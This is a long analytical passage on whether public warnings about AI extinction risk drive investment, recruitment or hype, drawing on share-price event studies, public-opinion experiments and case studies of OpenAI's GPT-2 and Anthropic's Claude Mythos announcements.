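One of the small companies is C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses and trades under the ticker symbol AI. When its shares rose on 30 March 2023, at least one writer took this as a sign that investors saw the pause letter as proof of AI's promise.

The timing is slightly off, because 30 March was the second trading day on which investors could react to the letter. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported it at 6:34 a.m. New York time on 29 March, about three hours before the stock exchange opened. Anyone excited by the letter could have bought C3.ai that morning. Investors may have reacted late, but a late reaction is harder to distinguish from the effects of other events in the meantime.

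Some rise in C3.ai's share price that day would also have been ordinary without the letter. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gained 0.6 percent as fears about the banking system faded, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 3/30/2023* (2023). C3.ai's share price tends to move more than the market. Google listed its beta as 2.06 in 2026, and if that also held in 2023, the market's gain alone would have lifted the share by about 1.2 percent. The price had also tripled in the first quarter of 2023, which takes an average gain of about 1.8 percent per trading day. A model fitted to that quarter would predict a rise of nearly 3 percent on 30 March without any letter.

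C3.ai often moved much more than that for little reason. Business Insider reported that on 6 February 2023, seven weeks before the pause letter, it rose by as much as 19 percent during the day, although the wider market fell and the company had announced nothing. It closed up 11 percent, while two other small AI companies, BigBear.ai and SoundHound, gained 21 and 40 percent. Reuters' *AI stocks rally in latest Wall Street craze sparked by ChatGPT* (2023) quotes a trader who called AI "the hot buzzword of the month".

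On 4 April, three trading days after the supposed reaction to the pause letter, C3.ai's shares fell 26 percent to $24.95, their worst day ever. According to Bloomberg Law's *C3.ai Plunges After Short-Seller Alleges Accounting Issues* (2023), the fall followed a letter to C3.ai's auditor from Kerrisdale Capital, an investment firm betting that the price would fall, which alleged serious accounting problems. Measuring the effect of the pause letter over a week instead of a day would therefore have wrongly attributed this loss to it.

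### The rally around the extinction statement

The extinction statement came out on the morning of 30 May 2023, during a rally in AI shares. Llewellyn-Smith (2023), in *Wall Street robots go long human extinction*, paired the statement with a chart of likely AI winners and joked that humanity would bet on its own destruction. He also cited a report that most mainstream investors had not taken part in the year's rally and that computer-driven buying had caused it. If so, prices could have risen without the statement persuading anyone to buy.

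C3.ai's rise that day was spectacular, and FXStreet's *C3.ai Stock News* puts it at 33.4 percent. The price it gives for the next morning implies that the share closed at about $45, up from about $34. The S&P 500 rose by 0.07 points to 4,205.52, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 5/30/2023* (2023), which is a gain of 0.002 percent. With the beta of 2.06 and no drift of its own, C3.ai's abnormal return was

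AR = 33.4% − (0 + 2.06 × 0.002%) ≈ 33.4%

Including the first quarter's average daily gain as drift lowers C3.ai's abnormal return to about 31.6 percent. Even if the stock's abnormal returns typically varied by 5 percent a day (an assumed figure), this one was more than six times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

A significance test can't show what caused the rise, however. FXStreet credited news about Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI systems. Nvidia's shares had jumped more than 25 percent the week before, after its results and sales forecast. C3.ai was also due to publish results the next day, and some buyers were probably speculating on them. The company doesn't build anything like AGI, so it seems unlikely that people would buy its shares because the statement had convinced them that superintelligence was near.

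Nvidia would be a more sensible purchase for such a person, and its price moved much less. Its last close before the statement was $389.46, according to IBKR Campus (2023), and it was trading at about $403 before the exchange opened on the 30th. It gained nearly 3 percent over the day, so it closed at about $401, and the whole gain, and slightly more, came before regular trading began. Early buyers may have seen the statement, which came out that morning, but NBC Bay Area described the rise as a continuation of the rally after the results.

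On 31 May 2023, Nvidia had its biggest one-day fall since late January (Business Insider, *Nvidia stock suffers biggest one-day decline in 4 months*, 2023). C3.ai fell too, and its sales outlook then disappointed investors. Other news arrived on the 31st, so these falls don't prove that the statement had no effect, but they show how much the measured effect depends on which day the researcher stops counting.

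### What releases do to prices

Research on how capability releases affect share prices has been more careful than newspaper coverage of how warnings affect them. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records of AI use from OpenRouter, a service through which customers reach more than 400 language models. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover about 2 percent of current worldwide use. They combined weekly growth in the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users into one measure, then estimated how closely each listed company's share price moved with it.

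In the five days around releases by the leading laboratories, the shares most closely tied to AI use outperformed the least closely tied by 1.7 percent. After adjustment for other known influences on returns, such as company size and recent momentum, the gap was 0.9 percent and only weakly significant. Releases by smaller laboratories had less effect. Releases by the leading laboratories are about the biggest AI news there is, so these figures are a useful benchmark for share price moves around warnings.

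Borri and colleagues also found that the shares most exposed to AI outperformed the least exposed by an average of 0.60 percent a week, and by 0.34 percent when they left out weeks with frontier releases. The average gap was 0.69 percent when they allowed for Google search interest in AI in estimating the exposures, so public attention doesn't seem to explain it. Because AI shares tended to outperform anyway, a warning published in a randomly chosen week would often have seemed to help them even if it had no effect.

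Attention can move prices even when there is little other reason for them to change, though. *The Influence of ChatGPT on Artificial Intelligence Related Crypto Assets* (Saggu and Ante, 2023) studied digital tokens connected with AI projects, none of which had a direct link to ChatGPT, from October 2022 to January 2023. It compared 16 AI tokens with 15 of the largest other tokens, weighting the comparison group so that its earlier trend matched that of the AI tokens. A simpler comparison had given mixed results, partly because the two groups had not always moved in parallel beforehand.

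In the month after ChatGPT's launch, the AI tokens gained 10.7 to 15.6 percent more than the comparison group, and over two months they gained 35.5 to 41.3 percent more. A broader set of 86 tokens gained much less, at most 13.2 percent over two months. Google searches helped explain the AI tokens' prices after the launch but not before it, and financial news wires had little influence. This suggests that the buyers were mostly amateurs.

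Of the market data, this comes closest to showing the mechanism behind the awareness hypothesis, since people heard about AI and bought assets with AI in the name. But they had heard about a product they could try, rather than a warning. The sample also ends before the warnings of 2023, and buying an existing token from another trader doesn't fund research.

Bond yields have moved less consistently. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended Andrews and Farboodi's study of bond yields to 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025. The releases included 24 closed models, which only their makers can run or modify, and 23 open ones. Long-term US government bond yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release, as in the earlier study, but rose by about the same amount around the typical open release. Across all 47 releases, the change was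 close to zero.

Björkegren thinks the earlier estimates were puzzlingly large. Together they imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was around 4.25 percent. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, this would mean investors had cut their estimate of the yearly chance of either limitless plenty or extinction by three percentage points, while forecasters were expecting AGI sooner and sooner. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that made forecasters expect AGI sooner and those that made them expect it later. If bond investors were responding to beliefs about AGI, that difference should have been easy to see.

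He also found hints that American technology companies' shares did worse around open releases, but the results were too noisy for him to say much.

Another problem is that his window runs from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. This includes every famous warning of spring 2023, so the effects he measures for releases may partly be effects of the warnings.

### What risk news does to prices

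*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, the study of Wall Street Journal articles, is closer to the subject of warnings. It counts articles that contain at least one term from a list about AI and one from a list about risk. Such articles made up 0.31 percent of the newspaper's output in 2016 and 7.70 percent in 2025. The paper used a statistical model to sort them into 18 recurring topics, kept 14 of these, and matched those to seven kinds of risk in a database maintained at MIT.

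Four kinds of AI risk had enough news for a daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Misinformation was the only one for which the shares most sensitive to the measure reliably earned more than the least sensitive. The gap was 0.49 to 0.57 percent a month after standard adjustments, or roughly 6 to 7 percent a year. The result held in 30 versions of the test and in the years before ChatGPT.

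The misinformation measure mostly reflected government action. It peaked when the European Union passed its AI Act, when American executive orders and state laws were adopted, and when technology companies made voluntary safety commitments. The paper's interpretation is that these events made policy clearer, and that investors want extra return for holding shares that do badly when policy is unclear. That would fit the idea that shareholders care more about the rules that follow a warning than about the danger it describes.

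Warnings about losing control of AI would mostly belong to another of the seven categories, AI system safety and failures. The paper couldn't test that category because the news topics produced no measure for it. The paper also looks at which shares earned more over ten years, so it doesn't show whether any share rose on the day the extinction statement appeared.

### An event study of the warnings

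None of these four papers examines share prices on the days of the warnings themselves, and there may be no published study that does. Such a study would cost little because the prices are public. The two books in the list of major warnings are poor candidates because reviewers had copies in advance and readers took months to read them. The 2015 letter is also a poor candidate because few listed companies' values depended on AGI at the time. The table lists the other candidates and Coxon's 2026 resignation post.

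| Warning | First trading day | Nearest competing news | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and TIME article | 29 March 2023 | Bard 6 trading days before, GPT-4 11 before | Yes, as one event |
| Hinton's departure | 1 May 2023 | PaLM 2 seven trading days after | Yes |
| Extinction statement | 30 May 2023 | Nvidia's forecast three trading days before | Yes, without Nvidia and C3.ai in the main test |
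| *AI 2027* | 3 April 2025 | President Trump's tariff announcement the evening before | No |
| Superintelligence statement | 22 October 2025 | OpenAI's browser one trading day before | Yes |
| Coxon's post | 8 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra's rollout two trading days before | Yes |

That leaves five events. *AI 2027* has to be excluded because share prices fell steeply on the day it was published, for reasons unrelated to AI.

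The study should measure share prices over two days for each event, the first trading day and the next. A longer window after Coxon's post would include Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, which appeared the following weekend. When a warning's publication time is known, minute-by-minute prices would be better still. If chip shares jumped within half an hour of the extinction statement, for example, Nvidia's results from the previous week would be a much less plausible cause.

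Comparing two groups of shares would help to separate excitement about AGI from hope that a pause will protect the leading companies. The first group would be companies that build or fund leading models, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, and the second would be chip suppliers, such as Nvidia and AMD. A pause would protect the first group from new competitors but reduce chip sales.

| What investors conclude from a warning | Builders | Chip suppliers |
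|---|---|---|
| AGI is nearer or more valuable than they thought | Rise | Rise |
| Governments will hold back the whole industry | Fall | Fall |
| A pause will protect the companies already ahead | Rise | Fall |

Each group of companies should count as one equally weighted portfolio, so that a single erratic share can't determine the result. Small companies such as C3.ai belong in a separate test.

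The study would subtract the movements of the market and the technology sector, as usual. It would also control for the steady advantage that Borri and colleagues found for AI shares in quiet weeks, which the warnings would otherwise appear to have caused. Finally, it would use comparison days without a famous warning, each as many trading days from some other release or forecast as the warning was from the release or forecast near it. The researcher should publish the dates, firms and window before looking at any prices.

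The awareness hypothesis would gain support if share prices in both groups rose more on average on warning days than on nearly all sets of comparison days, and if the gain lasted at least a month. The support would be stronger if warnings about superintelligence raised prices more than warnings about misuse. A fall in both groups would count against the hypothesis, at least for shareholders. A rise among builders alone would suggest that investors expected protection from rivals, which is a different way for warnings to help the companies.

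With five events, the study could detect only a large effect. Suppose a group's two-day return, after controls, has a standard deviation of 2 percent. The average over five events then has a standard error of about 0.9 percent, and the true effect would have to be about 2.5 percent for the study to detect it four times in five. That is larger than the 1.7 percent gap that Borri and colleagues found around frontier releases, so the study would probably miss warnings that affected prices as much as those releases did. Detecting a 1 percent effect would take about 31 events. A researcher could get more events by adding lesser warnings under a fixed rule, such as including every warning that three named newspapers reported on the same day.

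An average close to zero would still be useful, because it would make a rise of more than about 1.8 percent unlikely. But Nvidia was worth roughly $1 trillion on the day of the extinction statement, so even with that result, a warning could have added as much as $18 billion to its value.

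## Experiments and surveys on people who hear warnings

Researchers can ask people whether they read a warning and what they believed afterwards, while share prices only show what investors did that day. Some have also assigned warnings at random, so that other events, such as the release of GPT-4, can't explain a difference between people who read one and people who didn't. However, most of these studies measure fear or support for regulation among the general public, whereas the awareness hypothesis is about a small number of founders, investors and officials.

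### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter to ask why they had signed. Their class paper, *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), was not peer reviewed. Thirty-seven signatories contributed, and the students spoke with 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power.

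The letter's signatories mainly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious, and that they had probably slowed down. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let researchers or ethicists get in their way. This is the temptation that critics of the warnings have in mind, but Perilli was describing it in people who were already building AI.

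One purpose of the letter was publicity, which the signatories expected to produce caution. The students did not ask in either of their two questionnaires whether publicity might also draw people into building AI. Their sample also leaves out anyone who refused to sign because they feared advertising the technology.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on warnings. In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some participants read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the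 *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics.

The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 0.28 points above the control group's in the February experiment and 0.25 points above it in June. The June experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which the difference was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. This agrees with the Forum analysis of Google searches and counts against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms.

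For the awareness hypothesis to hold, the headlines would have to make AI seem more powerful. The main question, how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, can't show this, because a reader newly impressed by AI and one newly frightened by it could give the same answer. In the May experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about the perceived power of AI, but the main text of their paper doesn't report the answers. The data are public, so somebody could check. If the four groups were the same size, about 750 people each, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a small shift of 0.15 standard deviations.

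A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the result for individuals but notes that the result does not show how such stories affect funding or regulators' attention.

### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience at the start and end how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

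The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change, because participants chose from seven ranges and the median moved up only one, from the range of 40 to 60 percent. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The people who had heard least about the subject changed their estimates most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

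| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern fits the theory that a warning matters most to people who haven't yet considered the argument. But the study had no control group, and the participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the talk was 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. They may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was a co-author of the study. A future organiser could fix some of these problems by drawing lots for seats at an oversubscribed event and surveying the people who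 missed out.

The survey measured fear and support for making AI risk a global priority. It had no questions about whether the talk had made AGI seem closer, or whether anybody now wanted to invest in AI or work on it. The audience would have been a good one to ask, since 23 of the 89 worked in scientific fields outside universities.

### Researchers who could build AI

Only one of these experiments tested warnings on people with the skills to build AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and one from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,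 describes a dramatic near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI misuse that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, and two of these come close to testing the awareness hypothesis. At the start, 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, and 42 percent agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If warnings convince experts that AGI is feasible, agreement should rise for the first statement and fall for the second. Field found no statistically significant change from any of the texts. Some readers rejected the forecasts outright, and one compared them to assuming that a computer with as many transistors as the brain has neurons must be as intelligent as a person.

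But the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an assumed figure), the true difference between two texts would have to be about 0.7 points on the five-point scale for a comparison to detect it 80% of the time. That is more than twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines.

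*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay by someone who had recently moved into AGI safety, describes the same resistance from personal experience. The author found it surprisingly easy to convince laypeople and very hard to convince experts. A friend who had worked at DeepMind accepted that AI might become dangerous but expected AGI to take 30 years or never arrive. The author thought that frightening behaviour by released systems, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, was narrowing such disagreements. If so, people came to see AGI as near more because of the products than because of the arguments.

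### Wanting to beat China

Warnings might also increase public support for a race with China. The best experiment on this, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (part of a January 2019 report), predates ChatGPT. All respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. One urged heavy American investment to stay ahead of China, another quoted Musk warning that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all.

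The article with Musk's warning lowered agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI even if doing so risks a worse arms race. The report gives the drop as 27 percent but doesn't specify what that is a percentage of. The other two articles had little effect. This is evidence against the hypothesis that warnings increase support for investment, but Musk's warning was about the race itself. A warning about superintelligence gives readers a reason to fear the technology, and perhaps also to fear that China will build it first.

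*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a more recent survey of 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that some respondents see military AI as a strategic necessity.

The finding is only a correlation, and the measure of risk combined existential threats with unemployment, loss of control over people's lives and the manipulation of voters. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, which would produce the same pattern. Belief in AI's benefits was the strongest predictor of support for military AI.

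Many Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. People more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT thought American leadership was more important, but they were no more worried about China leading. This suggests that familiarity with AI products makes people want their country to lead, although the survey included no questions about warnings. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent thought American leadership extremely or very important. The two surveys used different scales, so the lower number doesn't show a decline.

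Fewer people support leading in AI when a question mentions the safety tradeoff. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful approach to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for caution, and its question linked the careful option to keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. In April 2026, a majority still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). Years of warnings had evidently not persuaded most American voters to race regardless of the risks, though officials could still decide to.

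### Recruitment

Warnings could also speed up AI by drawing in talented people who come to work on its dangers and end up making it more capable. Landau-Taylor describes laboratories recruiting at effective altruist conferences, and OpenAI's founders used their concern for humanity to attract staff. These examples show that the laboratories looked for recruits among people worried about AI, but not how many they hired or what work those people did.

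Field's survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge safety fellowship. They gave the idea that existing methods could produce AGI an average rating of 3.57 out of 5, against 2.40 from academics and 2.29 from people in industry. They were also the most worried group, and most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". But Field sampled them through a safety fellowship, so he would have missed people who also thought AGI was feasible and had gone on to build AI at OpenAI or Anthropic.

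The safety field was also very small when the famous warnings of 2023 appeared. Struckman and Kupiec cite an estimate that only 80 to 120 people in the world worked full-time on alignment, while thousands of engineers worked to make AI more capable. If there were 3,000 such engineers (an invented number), adding all 120 alignment researchers would have increased their number by only 4 percent. The effect could be larger if some of the recruits were exceptional enough to found their own laboratories.

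Counting where graduates of safety programmes work does not by itself show whether the programmes increase work on AI capabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme trains 200 people, 60 of them join leading laboratories, and 15 of those work on capabilities. That is 7.5 percent of all graduates but 25 percent of those at laboratories, and each side of the argument will prefer a different figure. If ten of the 15 would have become AI engineers anyway, the programme added five. If it also persuaded 20 engineers to leave capability work for safety research, the laboratories have 15 fewer people working on capabilities than they would have had without it. Jobs are also hard to classify, because some safety research helps laboratories sell their models.

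### An experiment on the people who matter

Researchers mostly study the public's fears because campaigners and lawmakers want to know what voters will support. In a typical study, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups in July and August 2026 to find a story that would build support for safety rules among both conservatives and liberals. The story it found began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the attack on Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophe.

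Some standard survey questions can't detect temptation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a single scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". An investor who thinks AI is both an enormous opportunity and an enormous risk has to choose a point in the middle, the same answer as someone with no opinion. Jungherr and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring benefits and risks separately.

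Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effects on the environment. Positive messages increased support for government subsidies to adopt AI and reduced support for regulating it. A similar experiment could test how a warning about extinction affects support for subsidies and regulation.

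A better test of the awareness hypothesis would recruit graduate students in machine learning and people who invest in start-ups. Each would read one of three texts, assigned at random:

- a warning that superintelligence is near and could kill everyone
- the same account of what AI will soon be able to do, without the danger
- an article about AI that mentions neither

Comparing the warning with the neutral article would measure the warning's total effect. A comparison with the account of AI's abilities would show whether danger attracts or deters people who already expect the technology to arrive. Participants would estimate the chance that AGI arrives within ten years and the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

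Participants would also make choices with real consequences. Investors could divide $1,000 of the researchers' money between a fund of AI developers and a fund of other technology companies, and keep the proceeds after a year. Students could ask the researchers to send their CV to a team building more capable models, to a safety team or to neither. The researchers would contact everyone again a year later, because an effect measured minutes after reading may fade.

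Suppose 10 percent of students in the neutral group ask for an introduction to a capability team. With about 200 students reading each of the three texts, or 600 in all, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent. Detecting a rise to 13 percent with the same probability would take about 1,770 students per text, or 5,300 in all. About 8 percent of the people Field contacted completed his survey. At that rate, the researchers would have to email about 66,000 students to get 5,300 responses.

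Even a large experiment now could not show what effect *Superintelligence* had in 2014. By 2026 most students and investors have heard that AI might kill everyone, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more warning. It would also miss founders because they are so rare. If a warning turned one reader in 10,000 into the founder of an AGI laboratory, the expected number among 1,770 readers would be about 0.2.

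Researchers could compare founders of AGI laboratories with people of similar age and training who didn't start one, and find out how many in each group had come across the argument for superintelligence before the laboratories were founded. They would need emails, reading lists or conference records from the time, since later recollections are less reliable.

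## Warnings that AI companies issue about their own products

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the companies that build it, and critics say these companies warn in order to sell. This differs from the awareness hypothesis, under which a campaigner's warning may bring money into AI against her wishes, because a company that warns in order to sell wants the money to come in.

### The marketing argument

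*Afraid of AI?* (2023), a Los Angeles Times column by Brian Merchant, makes the fullest early case that AI companies benefit from warning about their own products. It came out two days after most of the press reported the pause letter. Merchant argued that Altman and Sutskever kept telling the public how frightening their product was because fear suited their marketing. He thought ordinary users would be curious to try something so alarming, and that companies, which he expected to supply most of OpenAI's income, would buy it for fear that their competitors would get it first. He based this on historian David Noble's finding that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely for fear of missing out.

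A warning doesn't have to mention extinction to attract buyers. OpenAI published a paper estimating that language models could affect at least half of the tasks in about 19 percent of jobs. A manager may find that estimate a better reason to buy than a warning about extinction.

Phillips (2026) applies the argument to investors. He argues that they will bet heavily on a company that can end the world, because such a company controls the future and their losses won't matter if the world does end. He contrasts this with Ford, whose chief executive doesn't launch a pickup truck by explaining how much deadlier it will make the roads. In the earlier formula, the investors Phillips describes count almost none of the harm.

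In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies want weaker regulation, and that their executives talk about future catastrophes so that lawmakers pay less attention to present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He compares this to December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives more likely saw how well the story worked than planned the strategy together.

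His main example is the pause letter, which he says some executives signed and none obeyed. That fits Musk, but *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) noted that executives from the major AI companies had not supported the letter. The extinction statement is a better example for his case because several of them signed it.

Critics often call all this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, introduced in a 2021 essay. LeCun (2023), a pioneer of deep learning who then worked at Meta, explained it as work that magnifies the imagined dangers of a technology and so feeds on its advocates' hype. Vinsel was criticizing critics of technology, so the word fits Marcus's complaint about independent doomsayers better than a company's warnings about its own products.

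The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff dismissed the extinction statement as a bluff by people who were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. In an email to the magazine he added, "They mean well. Most of them," which suggests he thought a warning could be both hype and sincere.

### Replies to the argument

Most leaders of the largest technology companies play down the danger of AI, which is evidence against the idea that talk of extinction helps sell it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven in a New Yorker profile that November. Nvidia's value grew from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg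 met Elon Musk in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that Facebook's AI would harm the world.

Altman warned of extinction in 2015 but talked about it less as OpenAI grew. His September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention it.

These examples show that a company can attract enormous sums without frightening anyone, but fear might still help a young laboratory, which needs attention more than Microsoft does. Altman might also have dropped the subject because it had already attracted enough attention.

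Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge differently in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website. They argue that a company's motives are slight evidence of how far to trust its executives and no evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. They also write that "we" spoke to Altman and Musk before the two founded OpenAI, and told them that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. The "we" may mean Soares or colleagues, since Yudkowsky recalled in 2022 that he had never met Altman.

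Much of the disagreement about these warnings comes from confusing whether a company believes its warning, whether the warning is true, and whether it brings in money. Altman's 2015 emails are fairly good evidence that he was worried, but they don't show that the danger is real. An outside test could show that a model is dangerous even if the company only publicised the danger to win customers. A rise in investment after a warning doesn't show whether the company was sincere or whether the warning was true.

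### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. The company said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would hold back the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, and didn't mention extinction. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and ended the announcement by saying that it was hiring.

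The press made OpenAI's announcement sound more dramatic. The next day, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) in the *Independent* described the software as "too dangerous to make public". That phrase isn't in the announcement, but journalists were still attributing it to the company in 2026. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was deliberately creating hype, while people working on AI policy were largely positive. EFF, a digital rights group, called the debate important but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

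OpenAI then released the model in stages. The credibility scores in the table come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how believable they found each version's text.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters (millions) | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 | 8% | |
| May | 355 | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 | 100% | 6.91 |

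By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had built an open version, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but apparently few people had tried to do so.

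Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI on 22 July 2019, just over five months after the announcement. OpenAI (2019) said it needed a lot of capital for computing power and would license some of its technology to cover the cost. It had become a "capped-profit" company earlier that year, which let it offer investors a return.

Microsoft's internal emails better explain why it paid. On 12 June its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates about OpenAI, DeepMind and Google's own AI group. In the passage that Windows Report quotes in *Email reveals Microsoft was mighty worried about Google gaining ground in AI*, Scott admitted that he had dismissed their game-playing systems. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate. The gap between Google and Microsoft in training models made him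 "very, very worried". *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) shows that Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief, Amy Hood, to explain "why I want us to do this".

Scott had the fear Merchant described, of falling behind a competitor, but it came from studying what other companies could build. The quoted passages don't mention misuse or OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. Part of the email is redacted, so the omission is only moderately strong evidence that the warning had no influence. Scott signed the extinction statement four years later.

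### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to defensive computer security work under Project Glasswing. It reported that the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Amodei and Jack Clark had worked on the GPT-2 announcement before they helped found Anthropic.

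The Decoder thought that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in 2019, had real evidence. *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, an article in the hostile newsletter Planet Earth and Beyond, quotes LeCun as calling the claims "BS from self-delusion". It reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute found the announcement vague and suspected Anthropic had designed it to attract investment without much scrutiny. It also notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public by the end of the year and had just had weeks of bad press over its coding assistant, Claude Code.

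The newsletter also mentioned an OpenAI memo that described Anthropic as short of computing power, though OpenAI is a competitor. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to millions of customers anyway, it gave up very little by limiting access, and its restraint is weaker evidence of its sincerity.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic said, but praised the company for not releasing it. He relayed a friend's view that outsiders can't tell real concern from fear-mongering used as marketing, and both saw this as a reason for government oversight.

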